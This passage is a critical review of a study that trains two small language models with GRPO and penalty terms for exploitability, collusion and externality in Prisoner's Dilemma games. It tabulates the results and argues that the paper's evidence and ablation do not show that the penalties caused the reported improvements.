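Externality is the closest of these to empathic weighting, whereas the exploitability penalty protects the model itself. Arumugam and colleagues first fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B-it and Qwen 3.5-4B on example games and then trained them on this objective with GRPO. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the weights were 2.4 for exploitability, 1.0 for collusion and 1.8 for externality:

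| Model and stage | Own points per round | Lead of hostile partners | Shortfall in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 2.741 | 0.703 | 0.155 |
| Gemma, after examples | 2.719 | 0.828 | 0.153 |
| Gemma, after penalties | 2.745 | 0.703 | 0.159 |
| Qwen, original | 1.641 | 5.000 | 0.146 |
| Qwen, after examples | 1.773 | 3.125 | 0.278 |
| Qwen, after penalties | 2.379 | 1.250 | 0.261 |

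Gemma ended up no less exploitable than it was originally. The paper's text gives its exploitability as 0.625 at every stage, which leads to the same conclusion. Qwen became much harder to exploit, but its shortfall in the total was larger than before any fine-tuning. These results provide no evidence that training led either model to give more weight to the joint outcome.

It is also doubtful that the penalties caused Qwen's improvement. GRPO compares attempts with one another, so a penalty common to all cancels out. If two attempts earn 3 and 5 and both lose 2, the second is still 2 better than the first. Arumugam and colleagues recognise this problem and say they avoid it by estimating exploitability separately for each attempt, but their equations and algorithm subtract the same penalty from every attempt. Even separate estimates would come from other games against hostile partners, so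 they would reveal little about which moves in the attempt itself were good.

The paper's ablation doesn't show whether the penalties had any effect, because it keeps all three and changes only how the algorithm compares rewards. Exploitability was about 0.33 when the algorithm compared whole episodes and 0.312 when it compared individual rounds, a small difference given the reported uncertainties of 0.02 and 0.011. The paper also claims an improvement over training on payoff alone, but it reports no results for that training, only for the original models, the models trained on examples and those trained with penalties. Repeating the last training stage with all three penalty weights at zero would provide the missing comparison.
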